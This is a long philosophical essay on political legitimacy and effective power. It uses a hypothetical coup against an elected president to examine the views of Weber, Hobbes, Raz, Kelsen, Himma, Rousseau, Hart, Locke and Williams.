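# Legitimacy and Effective Power: Whether Either Can Stand Alone, and Why Testing Them Can End in War

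## What legitimacy and effective power mean

Political legitimacy is the right to rule, or at least a moral justification for exercising ruling power. Effective power is the ability to get directives followed, including by people who resist them. Most governments claim legitimacy and have considerable effective power, and in ordinary times few people need to distinguish the two. The difference matters when two claimants want to rule the same place and the one with the better right to rule is not the one who controls the troops. A claimant is any person, government, company or institution that asserts a right to decide a matter for others. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and students of war have written about such cases, often using the same words in different senses.

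Suppose a president wins a national election under rules that every large party accepted beforehand. Eight months into the term, a general moves two brigades into the capital. The president escapes to a neighboring country and keeps issuing decrees from a hotel there. The general controls the ministries, the central bank, the airport and the state broadcaster, and falsely tells the country that the president stole the election.

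Who has the right to rule, who people believe has it, and whose orders people follow are three separate questions. A theory that grounds the right to rule in a fair vote gives it to the president. The broadcasts may have persuaded half the country that the ballots were fake, which would raise the general's perceived legitimacy without changing whether the vote was fair. A customs officer who voted for the president and thinks the general is a criminal may still hand over the day's receipts to the general's men. And the president's decrees may still be obeyed in a mountain province where the governor ignores the capital.

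### Effective power and de facto authority

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whether that probability rests on money, charm, a rifle or anything else. Weber thought this too broad for the study of rule, since almost any quality might let a person prevail in some situation. He therefore also defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", meaning the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has *Herrschaft* only if its managers can give the other banks orders, claim obedience to those orders as such, and probably get it.

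Effective power draws on both definitions, since it concerns commands, including those given to people who would rather not obey. Because Weber defined both notions as probabilities, they come in degrees and vary with the command and who receives it. The general can be nearly sure that drivers will stop at a roadblock but quite unsure that teachers in the mountain province will change the history syllabus.

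De facto authority requires more than bare political power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, October 2025 version), a state has de facto authority when it maintains public order and its subjects generally obey its rules because many of them, or some important group such as officials, think it has authority in the moral sense. An earlier version of the entry describes bare political power as working entirely through threats and offers. A gang that collects protection money from shops has this kind of power, even if nobody views the gang favorably and it does not keep order.

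Not everyone thinks de facto authority depends on people's attitudes toward the ruler. For the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin, as the earlier version notes, it is simply the capacity to keep order and to secure most people's obedience with commands and sanctions. On their account, the general has it as soon as the streets are quiet and people do as he orders. On the more common account, it also depends on whether people, at least his officers and civil servants, treat him as entitled to give orders.

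### Why "legitimate" has two meanings

Weber used "legitimate" descriptively. For him, a system of rule is legitimate to the extent that people treat its claim to rule as valid. He sorted these claims by why people accept them: the legality of the rules that put someone in office, the sanctity of tradition, or the exceptional qualities of a leader, which he called charisma. He wanted to explain why obedience lasts. Habit, fear and calculation of advantage all produce some obedience, but he judged them too unreliable to sustain a system of rule on their own, and thought it normally also needs people to believe it is legitimate.

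For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the belief is true. Weber held that sociology must abstain from value judgments, so he classified leaders as charismatic based only on how their followers regarded them. His examples include prophets, war heroes, shamans, and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who Weber thought might have been a very sophisticated swindler.

So if the general's colonels and enough civil servants take him for the savior of the nation, a follower of Weber can call his rule legitimate. Most political philosophers would say that he has de facto authority and that his legitimacy is still an open question. The two need not disagree about a single fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) illustrates the philosophers' usage with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an effective authority claims the right to rule and meets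 with enough acquiescence, whereas a legitimate authority actually holds that right. (Acquiescence means going along with a ruler, with or without approval.)

The political theorist David Beetham criticized Weber's usage. He argued that people have beliefs about what would justify a ruler as well as about whether the present ruler qualifies, and that an observer can check one against the other. Suppose most citizens in the example believe that only the winner of a fair vote may govern, but accept the general because they think the president cheated. The general is legitimate by Weber's measure because they accept him, but not by Beetham's, because he has not won a vote. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticized the other usage because he thought general theories of justification stay abstract and have little to do with how actual regimes have justified themselves. The British philosopher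 Bernard Williams sought a middle position, in which a state must supply basic goods such as security and also justify to its people how it supplies them.

From here on, "legitimacy" without a qualifier means the moral status, and "perceived legitimacy" means the belief, which is always held by a particular person or group. *Operationalizing Legitimacy* (Schoon, 2022) identifies three elements in definitions from across the social sciences: an object, an audience that confers legitimacy on it, and a relationship between the two. The general's officers may think he is entitled to rule while the dockworkers think he is a usurper, and foreign ministries will have their own views. A single figure for "the general's legitimacy" would average over people whose opinions matter in very different ways.

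### Three concepts of authority

The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority distinguishes three moral statuses that a state might have.

A state with a *liberty to rule* is justified in issuing directives and enforcing them by coercion, but nobody need have a duty to obey it or even to keep out of its way. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an army that must occupy a country to stop a third country's aggression. The army may be justified in coercing the inhabitants even though they may be justified in trying to escape. Their only reason to comply may be to avoid punishment.

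A *power to impose duties* is the ability to change, by following some procedure, what other people morally must do. People exercise a power of this sort over themselves when they make a promise. A state with this power can enact a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and thereby give drivers a duty to obey it and a duty not to hinder its enforcement. Most theorists add that such duties are content-independent, meaning that the driver's reason to comply comes from who issued the rule and how, and would still exist if the limit were 50. Some philosophers think a state can create only the duty not to interfere, which sounds much weaker than a duty to obey. According to the earlier entry, the gap is probably not large for citizens, because a citizen who disobeys is like a baseball player who ignores the umpire's calls and so stops the umpire from umpiring.

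A *right to rule*, in the full sense, includes both of these and adds a claim against the subjects, who then owe their obedience to the ruler in particular. Without that claim, a driver might have a duty to keep to the speed limit but owe it only to the other people on the road. Foreign governments have a duty not to interfere with a state that has the right to rule, but no duty to obey it, so some writers distinguish internal from external legitimacy.

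These statuses are easy to confuse in an argument. Suppose looting breaks out in the capital and the general imposes a curfew that saves lives. One could fairly argue that he is justified in enforcing it. That would give him a liberty, and only for the curfew. It would not follow that citizens must obey his next decree, still less that they owe him anything. The president claims much more from the hotel. A decree telling tax offices to withhold their receipts from the capital is meant to bind officials whom the president can neither protect nor punish. Philosophers disagree about whether a decree can bind anyone under those conditions.

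### How legitimacy and power combine

If the election did give the president the right to rule, and if exile has not ended it, the cases fall out like this:

| | Can get orders followed | Cannot get orders followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the right to rule** | The president before the coup | The president in exile |
| **Lacks the right to rule** | The general in the capital | A colonel whose own coup collapses at the barracks gate |

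Some theories leave parts of this table empty. Hobbes recognized no difference between effective and legitimate authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legitimacy. In his view, people can create a sovereign by agreeing among themselves or by submitting to a power that threatens them, and either sovereign is legitimate for as long as it protects them. The general would therefore count as legitimate once he could keep people safe, and the president, who no longer can, would not. Philosophical anarchists such as A. John Simmons hold that a state needs its subjects' consent to be legitimate and that states hardly ever get it, which puts nearly every government in history in the bottom row. The table leaves out perceived legitimacy because any of the four figures might have it or lack it.

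Legitimacy and power may also influence each other. The more familiar influence is that of legitimacy on power, which works through willing obedience. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume asked why the many submit to the few who govern them, when force is always on the side of the governed. He answered that rulers have only opinion to support them, meaning partly people's sense that government benefits them and partly their sense that this ruler has a right to power. Hume thought this was true of despots too. A sultan of Egypt might use his mamluk soldiers to drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead the soldiers themselves by their opinion.

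Hume argued that power depends on opinion even when a tyrant rules by fear, which seems the obvious counterexample. A tyrant's own bodily strength gives him only limited power, so the rest must come from what people think of him or from what they suppose others think. Power can therefore rest on opinion even if nobody sincerely believes in the ruler's right to it. Each colonel in the capital may privately despise the general but still obey him because he expects the other colonels to obey.

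Weber likewise emphasized the staff, the people who carry out a ruler's orders. He wrote that a ruler whose guards share his interests and whose subjects are helpless can drop even the pretense of legitimacy toward the subjects, but that the relation between ruler and guards still needs some basis. In *The Work of Legitimacy*, Eyal and Fu (2025) keep this emphasis on staff but drop the psychology. They treat legitimacy as whatever raises the probability of compliance, and argue that private belief is too unsteady to do this. The same person may obey today out of conviction, tomorrow for convenience, and the day after not at all. On their account, officials keep a system of rule steady by continually interpreting commands, settling what counts as following them, and defending them against challenge.

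Other social scientists keep belief at the center. Levi, Sachs and Tyler model two steps, a sense of obligation to obey authorities and then actual compliance with laws and regulations, so people can feel obliged and still not comply. Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that explanatory social science should drop the concept and describe the particular mechanisms that produce obedience in each setting. In all of these accounts, people are moved by something they think, say or do, so a right to rule that nobody believed in would not bring any soldiers to the president's side.

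Power could also affect legitimacy in two ways. First, it could lead people to believe that a ruler is legitimate. Hume observed that antiquity always gives rise to an opinion of right, so a general who lasts thirty years may come to seem entitled simply because he has lasted. Second, power could be a condition of legitimacy itself, so that a body unable to get its directives followed cannot have legitimate authority at all. The earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry on authority takes this view in passing, on the grounds that a state must be able to compel the unwilling, both to keep order and to assure willing subjects that it can do its job.

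### Tests of power and tests of right

A test of power is any procedure that shows which claimant would prevail if both resisted. A test of right is any procedure that shows which claimant is entitled to rule, whoever would prevail. The general tests his power when he orders a garrison to arrest the mountain governor and waits to see whether it marches. The president does the same by calling a general strike and counting the closed shops. A recount of the ballots bears on who is entitled to rule. A complete shutdown would not show that the president won the vote, nor would a clean recount show that the garrison will stay in its barracks.

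Even a test of power can be hard to interpret, because the parties have to agree on what counts as following an order. Eyal and Fu cite the US Supreme Court's order that the Trump administration "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador. The order led to an impasse over whether the administration had complied.

The two kinds of test also affect each other's results. If Hume was right that power rests on opinion, the general could lose some of his brigades after a recount that the officers trusted. People also sometimes treat a test of power as a test of right. In imperial China, according to Weber, defeat in war could count as a sign that the emperor lacked the virtue of a legitimate Son of Heaven, and might force him to do public penance or even abdicate. Droughts and floods counted as signs too, though they test neither an emperor's power nor his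 right to rule.

The president will not accept a recount by officials who take the general's orders, and the general will not accept one by the commission that certified the president. But either can start a test of power without the other's agreement, and the most destructive such test is war.

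## Philosophical argument: must a legitimate authority be able to act?

Many philosophers think that effective power is a condition of legitimate authority, however good a claimant's right to office. If they are right, the decree that the exiled president sends to the tax offices does not give officials in the capital a duty to withhold anything. The usual argument starts from what authority is for:

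1. Some urgent tasks, such as keeping order or coordinating a large population, get done only if most people follow one set of directives.
2. What justifies a body's authority over other people is that it gets such tasks done.
3. A body can get them done only if people follow its directives or it can enforce them.
4. So a body whose directives people ignore, and which cannot enforce them, has no legitimate authority.

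The conclusion makes power necessary for legitimate authority but not sufficient, so the general meets only one condition. The second premise is the most disputed, because anyone who thinks that authority comes from consent or from a fair vote will deny it. The third premise depends on what "can" means. Almost any claimant could do the job if everybody obeyed, and the president could run the country from the hotel tomorrow if the whole country decided to listen. To exclude such cases, "can" has to mean that, as things now stand, people would follow the directives or someone would enforce them.

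### Protection, coordination and service

Hobbes required a sovereign to be able to do only one thing, protect his subjects. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that they owe the sovereign obedience "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which he can protect them. He argued that people have a natural right to defend themselves when nobody else can, and that no covenant can make them give it up. They obey in order to be safe, so when the sovereign can no longer protect them, they may look for safety in their own sword or someone else's. Hobbes also says that laws can't protect anyone unless somebody with a sword enforces them. Subjects' duty to obey ends even when the sovereign has done nothing wrong, for example when he loses the power to protect them through bad luck in battle.

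The legal philosopher John Finnis based his version of the argument on the need for coordination. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he argued that a group can settle a common problem only by unanimous agreement or by authority. Large groups hardly ever agree unanimously, so they need someone whose word people will in fact accept. Finnis held that a person normally has authority only if nearly everyone will go along with what that person says, and that this is also enough to give the person authority unless another consideration defeats it.

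Suppose a river floods the capital, and its two bridges can each carry traffic in only one direction. The general's police send people out over the north bridge and bring ambulances in over the south. The president, speaking from the hotel, announces the opposite arrangement, which is slightly better. A driver who obeys the president will meet the ambulances head-on. For this task, the president's better claim to office gives the driver no reason to take the south bridge.

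Finnis also thought that the opportunity to solve a community's problems brings a responsibility to solve them. Leslie Green, another legal philosopher, took up this idea in *The Duty to Govern* (2007). If authority exists for the sake of a task, then whoever can perform the task may have a duty to govern as well as permission. But a claimant who cannot perform it has no such duty, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

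Raz's version, which he called the service conception, is the broadest. In his view, authorities serve their subjects by helping them do what they already have reason to do. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepts the authority's directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. Raz added that an authority should base its directives on those same reasons. He also held that the test applies only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself, so even a matchmaker with excellent judgment has no authority over whom people marry.

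Because the test applies person by person, a government can have authority over some people and not others on the same matter. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs even if the neighbors are. In Raz's theory, the need for power follows from what authority is for. He thought there was a strong case that no political authority can be legitimate without de facto authority, because much of the reason for having one is that it solves coordination problems, and a body that nobody follows can't solve them. But knowledge can be useful without power. If the president's health minister, also at the hotel, knows that one batch of a vaccine is contaminated, patients will do better by heeding her warning, though no policeman will enforce it.

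Several critics doubt that good service is enough to justify authority. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argued that Raz cannot explain why people should comply with democratic decisions apart from the results those decisions produce. This matters for the president, whose only advantage over a competent general may be having won the vote. A related complaint is that the service conception justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) finds that Raz did limit what an authority may decide, though reluctantly and equivocally. If the general runs the ports and hospitals well, Raz's test could still favor him on those matters, and most of the president's voters would find that hard to accept.

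### When a legal system is in force

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that a legal system exists only if it is in force over the population it claims to govern, a requirement called the efficacy condition. Revolutionaries who proclaim a republic but cannot bring the population under control have therefore only attempted to create a new legal order. Adams defends Kelsen's thesis in *The Efficacy Condition* and notes that Austin, H. L. A. Hart, Raz and Finnis all accepted some form of it, though few theorists have spent much time on what it means.

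The condition applies to the system as a whole. A speed limit is still the law even if most drivers ignore it, and a court must still apply a statute that earlier judges overlooked. (Some legal systems let long disuse cancel a rule, but only because another rule of the system provides for it.) Adams compares law to chess. A player who moves a bishop wrongly once is still playing, but one who disregards nearly all the rules is not. Saying that the law forbids something where no legal system is in force is like telling people they are in check when they are not playing chess.

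The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha thinks even this requirement is too strict, citing Yap, an island group in Micronesia that was once under American trusteeship. Yap had a legislature, a few judges and attorneys, and a full legal code copied from the United States. Few ordinary people knew what the code contained. They handled a large share of their disputes by traditional means, and the state's legal system had no presence on most of the islands. Tamanaha concluded that the legal system existed as a social fact even though most people generally disregarded its rules.

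Adams replies first that the code did regulate the business of government and much of life in the capital, so Yap can be said to have had a legal system with a far smaller real jurisdiction than it claimed. Second, if Tamanaha means that a legal system could exist even if it governed only its own officials, Adams answers that it would be no different from a club, which is voluntary and makes rules for its members. Law controls a population outside the institutions that make it, which is why people can sensibly ask whether it is legitimate.

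The first reply makes the efficacy condition easier to satisfy than it sounds, since a system meets it if a few neighborhoods obey. Adams and Tamanaha agree about nearly everything that happened on Yap, but they disagree about whether an outer islander who had never heard of the code had legal duties under it. Adams would say no. Under the second reply, the president's cabinet would be a club rather than a government if it met weekly in the hotel and passed decrees by the constitutional procedure, but nobody outside the room acted on them.

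The condition is harder to apply to the whole country. People in the capital still keep their contracts and stop at red lights under statutes that parliament passed before the coup. The general can cite this as obedience to his government, and the president as obedience to the constitution. Kelsen held that old statutes which survive a revolution get their validity from the new order, and judges later had to decide whether to apply his theory to actual seizures of power. Adams thinks there is often no clear answer, because the line between a society governed by law and one that is not is vague.

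The efficacy condition alone does not determine whether an authority is morally legitimate, since a cruel legal system can be fully in force. The condition applies to the president only if the president's authority is an authority to make law. If no legal system links the president to the people in the capital, the president's decrees cannot change their legal duties.

### Is power part of what authority is?

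Kenneth Einar Himma, a legal philosopher at the University of Zagreb, treats power as part of the concept of authority. In *The Nature of Authority* (2024), he lists the properties that make a directive authoritative, and one is that it comes from someone with the power to impose their will on the subjects. He argues that an authority's function is to tell people what they must do, and that someone who cannot get them to comply lacks the means to perform that function.

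Himma argues that this power has to work through people's decisions, so moving someone's limbs through a microchip in the brain would not count as authority. He considers an oncologist an authority on cancer even if she never persuades a patient, because that kind of authority requires only expertise. But a police officer, who gives orders and need not explain them, has to be able to make drivers comply. Himma concludes that a directive is authoritative only if a threatened sanction backs it and is likely to deter enough disobedience for the authority to achieve its ends at least minimally. He calls this the Sanctions Thesis.

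The step from power to sanctions relies heavily on a dictionary definition of "impose one's will" as forcing other people to do what one wants. Raz had used the phrase to describe de facto authority, but he also thought that a society of angels could have law without sanctions. Himma replies that morally perfect beings would need rules only for pure coordination, such as which side of the road to drive on, and that such a minimal system could do none of the jobs that every actual legal system has done. That may be true of law, but if one angel tells the others to drive on the left and they all do so because she said it, she has solved their coordination problem without threatening anyone. The argument from the task requires only that people follow directives or that someone can enforce them, so it does not establish the Sanctions Thesis.

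Himma (2026) later clarifies, in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, that his thesis covers only de facto authority. Hostages generally obey their captors to survive, but the captors have only bare power. To have authority, a claimant must assert a right to give orders under some system of norms, and the subjects must accept that claim or at least acquiesce in it. The general therefore needs more than roadblocks to have authority, but he does not need to be morally justified. Himma says that even a crime boss can have authority over the members of a gang.

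To draw a conclusion about legitimate authority, one would have to add the assumption that it is a kind of authority in Himma's sense and so must have all the properties he lists. Walter Horn, in 3:16 AM's *Kenneth Einar Himma, The Nature of Authority*, is inclined to treat Himma's account as complete, with no separate question of legitimacy, but he acknowledges that Himma is careful not to go that far. The added assumption is questionable because most political philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat moral authority as the more basic notion and explain de facto authority in terms of it. If they are right, a feature of de facto authority need not be a feature of the moral status that people attribute to it.

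Himma's book was also one of the subjects of a 2026 symposium in *Problema*, a Mexican yearbook of legal philosophy. Himma's *Introduction* to the issue summarizes a paper by Miodrag Jovanović and Jules Rábanos that treats the World Anti-Doping Agency as a case of global authority that his framework has trouble accommodating. The agency writes the rules, but sports federations and national bodies impose most of the bans, so its power depends heavily on organizations it does not own. Another contributor, Julie Dickson, argues that it should not count against a theory if it implies that law has little of the authority it claims, though such results remain relevant when judging how well the theory succeeds. Any theory that makes power necessary will deny an exiled government much of the authority it claims, but on her view that alone would not refute the theory.

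### The usurper and the right to office

If authority requires power, a general with two brigades can apparently destroy a right that millions of voters gave the president. Worse, every official who deserts the president would weaken the president's right to govern as well as the ability to do so, so the theory seems to reward the crime of seizing power.

A defender can answer that the general does not gain the legitimacy the president loses. Power is only a necessary condition for legitimacy, so the capital may have no legitimate government for the time being. That is consistent with the argument, but it means the president, despite winning the election, has no more legitimacy than the general.

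A more satisfying answer distinguishes the right to hold office from the authority to bind people now. The right to hold office is a claim against other people, so the general must leave the palace and officials must not obstruct the president's return. The vote, the constitution and the length of the term determine who has this right, and force cannot change that. The authority to bind people now is a power to impose duties on them. Whether the president has it depends on whether the president's directives can achieve what would justify them.

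Suppose mutineers lock a ship's captain in a cabin while the ship is among rocks, and the captain shouts a course through the door. The captain still has the right to command. The mutineers have wronged the captain and ought to open the door, and the captain will not need to be reappointed once they do. But if the lookout and the engine room are following the first mate, a helmsman who steers the captain's course will probably wreck the ship, so the order does not bind him. An order to keep the logbook safe might bind him, since one sailor can carry it out alone.

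Hobbes made a similar distinction at the end of chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, which complicates his reputation for treating power and right as the same thing. He wrote that another person's act cannot end a monarch's right, although it can end the subjects' obligation. In his view, someone without protection may seek it anywhere but, having found it, must defend whoever provides it for as long as they can. He thought a ruling assembly, unlike a monarch, loses its right once an enemy suppresses it, because the assembly no longer exists to take power back.

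Under this distinction, a decree can bind some officials and not others. The order to withhold tax receipts probably does not bind a lone customs officer in the capital. If the other offices keep paying, the officer's refusal deprives the general of almost nothing, and the general's men will arrest the officer. In the mountain province, where the governor can shield the tax offices, the same order can bind them. The ambassadors may still answer to the president, in which case an instruction to keep issuing passports binds them too. The officer in the capital may have a duty not to help the general hunt down voters, but that duty would exist without any decree, because the hunt is wrong.

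A general strike works only if people walk out on the same day. Nearly everyone in the country knows who won the election, so if the president calls a strike for the first of March, workers have good reason to expect others to walk out that day. Perhaps no rival organizer could give them such a reason. The president could then have authority over the date of the strike without commanding any soldiers.

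Under this distinction, a test of power can refute a claim to authority over particular people at a particular time. If the garrisons ignore the president for a year, the president has no authority to direct them. This doesn't show that the general has authority, though, because power alone is not enough. The right to office can also expire while its holder is powerless. If the constitution gives a president a five-year term, someone who spends ten years in the hotel has no claim to resume it.

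### Consent without protection

Consent theorists reject the second premise. They hold that people have a right not to have others impose duties on them, and that no one else can waive it for them. Green, in *The Authority of the State* (1989), argued that only the consent of the governed can justify the state's claims to authority. A well-run ministry would then have no authority over someone who never agreed to it. Even critics closer to Raz have thought that serving people well is not enough for legitimacy. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz considered the complaint that legitimate political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and whether consent or membership in a community might supply it.

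But someone can think that both consent and power are necessary. Green himself holds that an authority must be effective. Consent would then explain why this ruler rather than another has a claim on these people, and effectiveness would explain why the claim is of any use. It also matters what people consented to. A passenger who promises to follow the captain's orders on a crossing has not obviously promised to follow orders that the captain radios from another ship after losing command. If citizens accepted a government in return for protection and working courts, their consent does not cover a government that can provide neither.

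This reply does not cover every case. Suppose three hundred members of the president's party swear to obey the president in exile whatever happens. Their oath may bind them within moral limits, much as any promise would, even if the president could not punish anyone who broke it. The argument from the task gives no reason to deny this, because their duty comes from the oath rather than the task. The exception is small, because the oaths create no duty for a customs officer who never swore one.

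Consent theory has the difficulty that, if consent is strictly necessary, a person could avoid a duty to obey even a perfectly just state by withholding consent for perverse reasons, or simply to enjoy the state's benefits without sharing the burdens. Philosophers who base authority on the tasks it performs avoid this result, but they must explain why an unwilling person owes obedience to whoever happens to be performing those tasks.

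### If everyone waits for everyone else

According to the argument from the task, people have a duty to obey a body only if it has authority, and it has authority only if people obey it. That looks circular. It would also mean that nobody has a duty to obey first, so no authority could ever get started.

People can start obeying for other reasons, so the circle is not vicious. They may want their wages, fear the police, or expect their neighbors to comply. Once enough people obey, the body can perform its task, which gives the others a new reason to follow it. Money works in much the same way. Shopkeepers accept banknotes because they expect other people to accept them, and the banknotes still have value. Himma goes further and says that a claim of right counts as true only if its subjects treat it as true, much as a contractual obligation exists only because the parties agreed to it.

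The reply has the uncomfortable consequence that a president's present authority depends partly on what military commanders guess about one another. Suppose a hundred garrison commanders would all rather serve the president, but each will declare for the president only if at least sixty others do too, since a smaller group would lose. All hundred will declare if they expect the others to, and none will if they expect the others to hold back. The commanders hold the same opinion of the president in both cases, but the president can direct the army, and so meet the power condition, only in the first.

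The argument also gives no commander a reason to move first. It justifies obedience to a body that already works, or that would work if it gave the order. A reason to help create such a body must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the president's right to office or from how badly the general governs. A well-known election result helps the president here because it identifies one person whom each commander can expect the others to obey.

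### Power on loan from allies

A neighboring state could lend the exiled president forty thousand troops. If borrowed troops satisfy the power condition, legitimacy seems to depend on whether foreign states choose to help. If borrowed troops don't satisfy it, the condition seems to exclude ordinary governments too, since every ruler relies on other people to enforce the law. A judge, for example, has no soldiers and relies on bailiffs whom somebody else pays.

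In answer to an example from the political philosopher David Estlund, Himma considers a bystander at a road accident who starts directing traffic around the wrecked cars. Drivers may be morally bound to do as she says, because people could get hurt otherwise, but Himma denies that she has authority over them. If a police officer deputizes her and lets her issue enforceable fines, she has derivative authority over that stretch of road for as long as the arrangement lasts, even though the power behind the fines belongs to the police.

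Even before the officer arrives, though, the bystander gets the traffic moving if the drivers follow her signals. On Himma's stricter view, she has no authority because she cannot penalize anyone. According to the argument from the task, she can have some, provided that the drivers' reason to follow her comes from her ability to coordinate them, but she has none if every driver ignores her.

So borrowed power can count, but only if the borrower can direct it. The neighbor's troops would give the president effective power if they enforced the president's decrees, including ones the neighbor disliked. If the president orders the neighbor's mining companies to pay their back taxes and the troops do nothing, the neighbor has the effective power, at least over mining. Duration matters as well. If the neighbor can withdraw the troops next month, the president can rely on them much more for a curfew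 tonight than for a pension system. None of this affects the president's right to office, because no ally granted it or can revoke it.

### How much power, over whom and for which tasks

No government gets everyone to obey, so the condition needs a threshold. Hart thought a legal system exists only if people generally obey its rules, or at least do not generally disobey them. Kelsen counted a rule as effective if people obey it or courts apply the sanction for breaking it. Adams sides with Kelsen, observing that nobody calls the American legal system ineffective for imprisoning so many people. But he requires only that enforcement be possible, so a law is no less effective when a prosecutor could bring a case and decides not to. On his version, a legal system is in force if most of its laws are obeyed, are enforced or could be enforced.

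In principle, a system could pass this test with almost no willing obedience. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that such a system would be hard to tell apart from an occupying army, and that people controlled only by force live under law no more than cats and dogs do. Adams answers that legal enforcement responds to the breach of an existing rule and follows a formal procedure, while a soldier may use a bayonet for any purpose. He also thinks the case is far-fetched, because a state would run out of resources long before it had punished nearly everyone.

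Himma sets the threshold at the level of compliance an authority needs to achieve its own ends at least minimally. A ruler who wants only customs revenue needs to control the ports, while one who wants to change what every child learns needs teachers in every village. This threshold fits the idea that power comes in degrees, but a claimant can meet it by wanting very little. The argument from the task is stricter, because the tasks that justify authority are urgent and a claimant cannot replace them with easier ones.

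A claimant can have authority over the people it can reach even if there are others it cannot. Adams requires control over more than a trivially small population, and limits the real jurisdiction to where the claimant has that control. Between 1987 and 1991, Estonia and the central Soviet government fought what people called a "war of laws", and Estonia eventually emerged as a separate legal entity while the Soviet system was still in force elsewhere. The president could likewise have authority in the mountain province and none in the capital. That authority would be fragile if the province's governor had few police. Adams makes a similar point about international law, which has no courts that states must submit to and so depends on obedience far more than national law does.

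The kind of power an authority needs depends on the task. Telling drivers which bridge to use takes hardly any force, because no driver wants to meet the ambulances, but it does take a signal that nearly everyone receives and expects others to follow. Collecting taxes requires auditors, and courts that can seize money from a rich man's bank account, because each taxpayer would gain by letting others pay, and even the willing may stop if they see cheats go unpunished. Protecting a city from armed gangs takes enough force to beat them. The health minister's warning about the vaccine takes only a reputation for being right and a way to reach patients.

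## Philosophical argument: why power alone gives no right to rule

Power may be necessary for legitimate authority without being sufficient for it. A surgeon needs steady hands, but having them does not entitle anyone to operate on a stranger. The general has the power that the argument from the task requires, at least in the capital, but his supporters still have to explain what gives him a right to rule. They could say that force itself gives him that right, that people have submitted to him, that he governs well, or that he has been in office too long for anyone to reopen the question. The last three answers are harder to dismiss than the first.

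### Force and obligation

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the "right of the strongest" means nothing. If force creates right, then whoever overpowers the strongest person gains that right, and anyone who can disobey without punishment may do so. The duty to obey would then bind only people who can be forced to obey, and they don't need a duty to make them do it. The word "right" therefore adds nothing to the word "force". People give way to force out of necessity, or at most out of prudence. A traveler may have to hand his purse to a brigand with a pistol, but his conscience would not require him to do so if he could keep it.

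Suppose the customs officer can hide a tenth of the day's receipts from the general's men. Duties matter most when people could get away with ignoring them, but if the general's right came from his force, the officer's duty to hand over that tenth would end once he could hide it.

Rousseau asked what kind of right perishes when force fails. One might ask the same of anyone who thinks authority requires power, but their view requires only that the government as a whole have power. A driver alone at a red light, with no police for miles, still has a duty to stop if the government is functioning. If right were the same as force, that driver would have no duty to stop.

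H. L. A. Hart made a related point about law. John Austin had defined law as the general commands of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey, backed by threats of punishment. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) objected that this definition also fits a gunman who demands money from a large number of people who have grown used to the racket. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. Saying that the gunman's victim was obliged to hand over the money mainly explains his motive, which was that he expected serious harm if he refused. An obligation does not depend on such fear, so a man who has to report for military service still has that obligation after he has bribed the police and no longer expects to be punished.

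Hart thought that Austin had left out rules that people accept as standards, especially rules about how to make law. If judges and ministry officials come to treat the general's proclamations as the proper way to make law, he is no longer in the gunman's position, and his decrees may create legal obligations. But Hart did not think that such rules had to be just. He pointed to the legal rights of masters over slaves, and he allowed that people might accept the rules out of fear, superstition or inertia. A usurper with a cooperative supreme court could therefore have legal authority, in Hart's sense, without any moral right to rule.

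### Submission after a conquest

Suppose the general has every civil servant in the capital sign an oath of loyalty while a soldier stands at the door. Hobbes would count the oath as binding for as long as the general protects them, but John Locke would not. In chapter 16 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke compared an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house, holds a dagger to the owner's throat and makes him sign away his estate. Locke argued that the robber gets no title to the estate, and that having a crown and many followers would not change this.

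Locke noticed that anyone who defends a conqueror by saying that the conquered agreed to obey concedes that the conqueror needs their consent. He argued that forced promises are not consent, and that just as a thief must return a stolen horse at once, someone who extorts a promise must release the person who made it. Rousseau thought that such a bargain leaves the two sides at war, since it gives the victor nothing beyond the force he already had.

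Locke was nearly as strict with a conqueror whose cause is just. Such a conqueror gains absolute power over the lives of those who took part in the unjust war against him, but none over their children or those who stayed out of it. He may take goods to repair his losses, but rarely the land, because a war usually destroys only a year or two of produce, which is worth far less than owning the land forever. The descendants of a conquered people keep the right to throw off their rulers until they have a government they willingly choose. Since they have no court to turn to, they may "appeal to heaven", which means fight.

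Locke's claim that forced promises do not bind is probably too strong. Soldiers who surrender promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority cites this as a commitment that binds even though the alternative is terrible. If such promises did not bind, an army would take a great risk by accepting a surrender. But a promise to stop shooting is much narrower than a promise to obey someone's laws for life. A garrison that surrenders to a general may have to stay out of the rest of the fighting, but its surrender doesn't oblige the surrounding town to pay him taxes.

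### What a ruler owes the people he coerces

Bernard Williams thought that a state must do more than provide security, though he did not require consent. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) calls the further requirement the basic legitimation demand, under which the state must offer a justification of its power to each person over whom it claims authority.

Williams thought this demand comes from the difference between politics and war. One group terrorizing another is the problem a state is supposed to solve. If the state's own power is to count as the solution, someone has to be able to explain to the people subject to it how it differs from that terror, and pointing to the state's victory does not explain this.

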